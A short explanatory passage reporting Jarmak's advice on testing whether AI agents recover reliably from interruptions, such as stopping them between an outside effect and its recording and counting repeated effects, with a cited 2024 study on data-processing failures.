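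Developers can measure recovery by interrupting an agent. Jarmak recommends stopping it at several points, including after an outside effect occurs but before it is recorded, and then counting how often the effect occurs. One successful restart is weak evidence that an agent recovers reliably. Jarmak cites a 2024 study of data-processing systems in which the same failure had different effects when the researchers caused it repeatedly.
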